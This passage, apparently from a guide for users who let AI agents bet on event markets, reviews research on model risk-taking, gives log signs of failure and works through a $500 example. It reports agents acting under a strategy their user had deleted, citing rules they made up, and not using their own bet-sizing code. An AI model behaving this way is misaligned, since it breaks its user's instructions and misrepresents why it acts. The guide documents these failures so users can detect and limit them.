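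In a second experiment, the models chose among gambles that all lost money on average. Telling them to set their own profit target increased the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%, and they often raised the target during the game. An instruction such as "Turn my $500 into $1,000" is therefore risky. Explicitly telling the models to maximise expected value reduced the harm from letting them choose their own stakes.

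All six models were small or are now old, and later research is mixed. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) found that willingness to gamble rose between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1, while aversion to losses largely disappeared. But most models in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) played fewer uncertain hands when they were short of chips, which is the opposite of chasing losses.

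Mikaelson and colleagues found that 2026 models were generally steadier than older ones and closer to risk-neutral (choosing whatever pays most on average). Their test used separate choices with no run of losses, so it cannot show whether these models would chase losses. Risk neutrality also doesn't make it safe to let a model choose its own stakes, because an agent that cared only about average dollars would put the whole account on any bet it thought favourable.

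The simplest protection is to fix the stake before the agent starts. If stakes can vary, the user should check for loss-chasing by comparing the average stake after a loss with the average after a win. Phrases such as "win back" or "recover" are a weaker sign. Lee and colleagues found that loss-chasing language became more common in five of the six models when they could choose their stakes, but *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-4.1's descriptions of its own feelings and risk-taking did not reliably explain its bets.

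### Other signs of trouble in the log

| What goes wrong | Sign in the log | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Trading for its own sake | Costs take most of the profit that the agent's own forecasts predict | Cap the number of bets |
| The agent departs from its strategy | An order breaks the current instructions or cites a rule that isn't in them | Stop the agent and check its earlier orders |
| Misread settlement rules | The agent records a win but the venue pays nothing | Exclude that type of contract |
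| False or planted text | One source changes the forecast sharply | Wait for an independent source |
| Crowding | The agent pays more than the price it recorded | Set a maximum price and avoid thin markets |

#### Trading for its own sake

If an agent forecasts a 62% chance and buys at 60 cents, its expected profit after Kalshi's fee is only about 0.3 cents a contract, even if the forecast is perfect. An agent whose log is full of such bets is trading just because it can. Some agents in Barton and colleagues' early tests treated the time since their last trade as a reason to trade again. In the second group, fees raised total losses from $148,000 to $217,000. Trading less would have slowed these agents' losses but not made them profitable, because they lost heavily even before fees.

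#### Saying one thing and doing another

In seven of the 25 KellyBench runs, the agent had code for sizing bets but never used it when placing them. In another run, GLM-5 wrote three documents criticising its own performance. It correctly attributed its losses to assuming a fixed 25% chance of a draw and overrating home teams, but it did not fix the problem.

Agents can also keep following old instructions. One agent in the second group opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its user had deleted, and was still citing it three weeks later. In Barton and colleagues' early tests, 57% of decisions to sell relied on rules the agents had made up, such as "Hierarchy rule #2". The figure fell to 3% after the team reworded the instructions and told agents not to treat their past decisions as precedents. A user can catch much of this by picking ten orders at random each month and comparing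 them with the instructions in force when each was placed.

#### Misread rules

Barton and colleagues' market regularly eliminated its least valuable token and compensated the holders. During testing, one token's price collapsed before its elimination, and agents placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours, although holding the token could have paid more. They took the falling price as proof that the investment had failed. The agents did better once their instructions explained the compensation before showing the price. Agents could make the same kind of mistake with an event contract, for example by forecasting the revised official figure when the contract settles on the first one.

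#### False news

All three models that Wang and Saxena tested sold their whole position after reading one fake headline. They did the same after reading a false press release from 2000 that had cut the market value of Emulex, a US technology company, by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes.

Before trading on a surprising story, the agent should wait for a second source that has its own evidence. If the story is true, the price will move during the wait, but most retail agents will lose little because faster traders will usually have acted already. The log should include a copy of what the agent read, in case someone later changes or deletes the page.

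#### Crowding

On the third day of Barton and colleagues' experiment, 1,544 of 3,454 active agents bought the same token within an hour. They could not communicate, but they all saw the same prices, and each purchase made the token look more popular to the next agent. In one rush to sell another token, 438 agents placed orders typically 9.5 seconds apart.

Wang and Saxena simulated a stock market with 400 agents that reacted as the tested models had. One fake headline caused a crash in every run without triggering the type of trading pause that US exchanges use for large stocks. Automatic halts and firm loss limits outside the models prevented the crashes. The simulation assumed that all the agents received the headline and sold within one decision cycle, so it shows what can happen but not how likely it is.

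A user cannot see what other people's agents are doing, but can see the price of each order. If an agent records a price of 60 cents and then pays 66, other agents buying the same contract may have pushed the price up by more than any edge the agent had. An order to pay no more than 61 cents prevents this, though it may never go through. The provider can see all its customers' orders, so it is better placed to limit how much they buy in total.

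### A $500 account after 60 bets

Suppose a user puts $500 into a separate account. The largest stake allowed is $10, or 2% of the opening balance, and trading stops if the balance falls to $350. As in the sample mandate, this balance counts every open bet as lost. The agent places 20 bets a month, all with the same stake, and reports to the user at the end of each month.

For simplicity, suppose every market has a favourite at 60 cents and an underdog at 40. For $9.60, the agent can buy 16 contracts on the favourite, plus a 27-cent fee, or 24 on the underdog, plus a 41-cent fee. Over three months it backs 40 favourites, of which 27 win, and 20 underdogs, of which 9 win. The agent estimates the favourite's chance of winning at 68% when it backs the favourite and 50% when it backs the underdog.

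| After 60 bets | Agent | Same stake on every favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Bets won | 36 | 38 |
| Money staked | $576.00 | $576.00 |
| Venue fees | $19.00 | $16.20 |
| AI charges | $6.00 | None |
| Profit after all costs | +$47.00 | +$15.80 |
| Return on money staked | +8.2% | +2.7% |
| Balance | $547.00 | $515.80 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.230 | 0.233, using market prices as forecasts |

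The agent's good results could be luck. It has made money, beaten the favourites and forecast slightly better than the market, but a 95% interval for its profit runs from a loss of $93 to a gain of $187. If the prices were fair and the agent had no edge, it would still do at least this well about one time in six.

The agent's lead over simply backing every favourite is even more fragile. The agent backed the favourite 40 times, so the whole difference comes from its 20 bets on underdogs. At fair prices, 8 of those would win on average, and 9 did. If one of those 9 had lost, backing every favourite would have made more money.

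The Brier scores differ by 0.004, with a margin of error of about 0.021. Reducing the margin to the size of the difference would take about 2,000 unrelated forecasts. The agent could make most of them without betting, but at 10 cents each they would cost $200, which is 40% of a $500 account. A provider could gather that many much more cheaply by combining its customers' records, as long as it counted forecasts on the same event only once.

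The user can be more confident about costs. Fees and AI charges came to $25, or 4.3% of the money staked, so the agent needs a 4.3% edge before costs to break even. The log also helps show whether the agent obeys its instructions. If the user checks all 60 bets and finds no broken rules, the agent probably breaks them in fewer than 5% of bets, at least under similar conditions.

A bad result would have been somewhat more informative. An agent with no edge would reach the $350 stop within 60 bets about 8% of the time, while one that lost an average of 20% of each stake before costs would reach it more than half the time. Reaching the stop is therefore a good reason to end the experiment, even though it could be bad luck.

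The user should choose the review date in advance, because early results can look convincing and then fade. In the production study, the team repeatedly calculated a p-value, the probability of seeing a result at least as strong by luck alone. It went from 0.0067 to 0.19 and back down to 0.0277. A user who looks every week and raises the stake after the first impressive report will often be acting on luck.

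After these 60 bets, the user has no good reason to raise the $10 stake. They could continue at $10 if they still accept the possible loss as the price of the experiment. They should stop if their only reason to continue is that the agent is $47 ahead. If the provider replaces the model, the user should repeat the paper trial and start a new count of bets.
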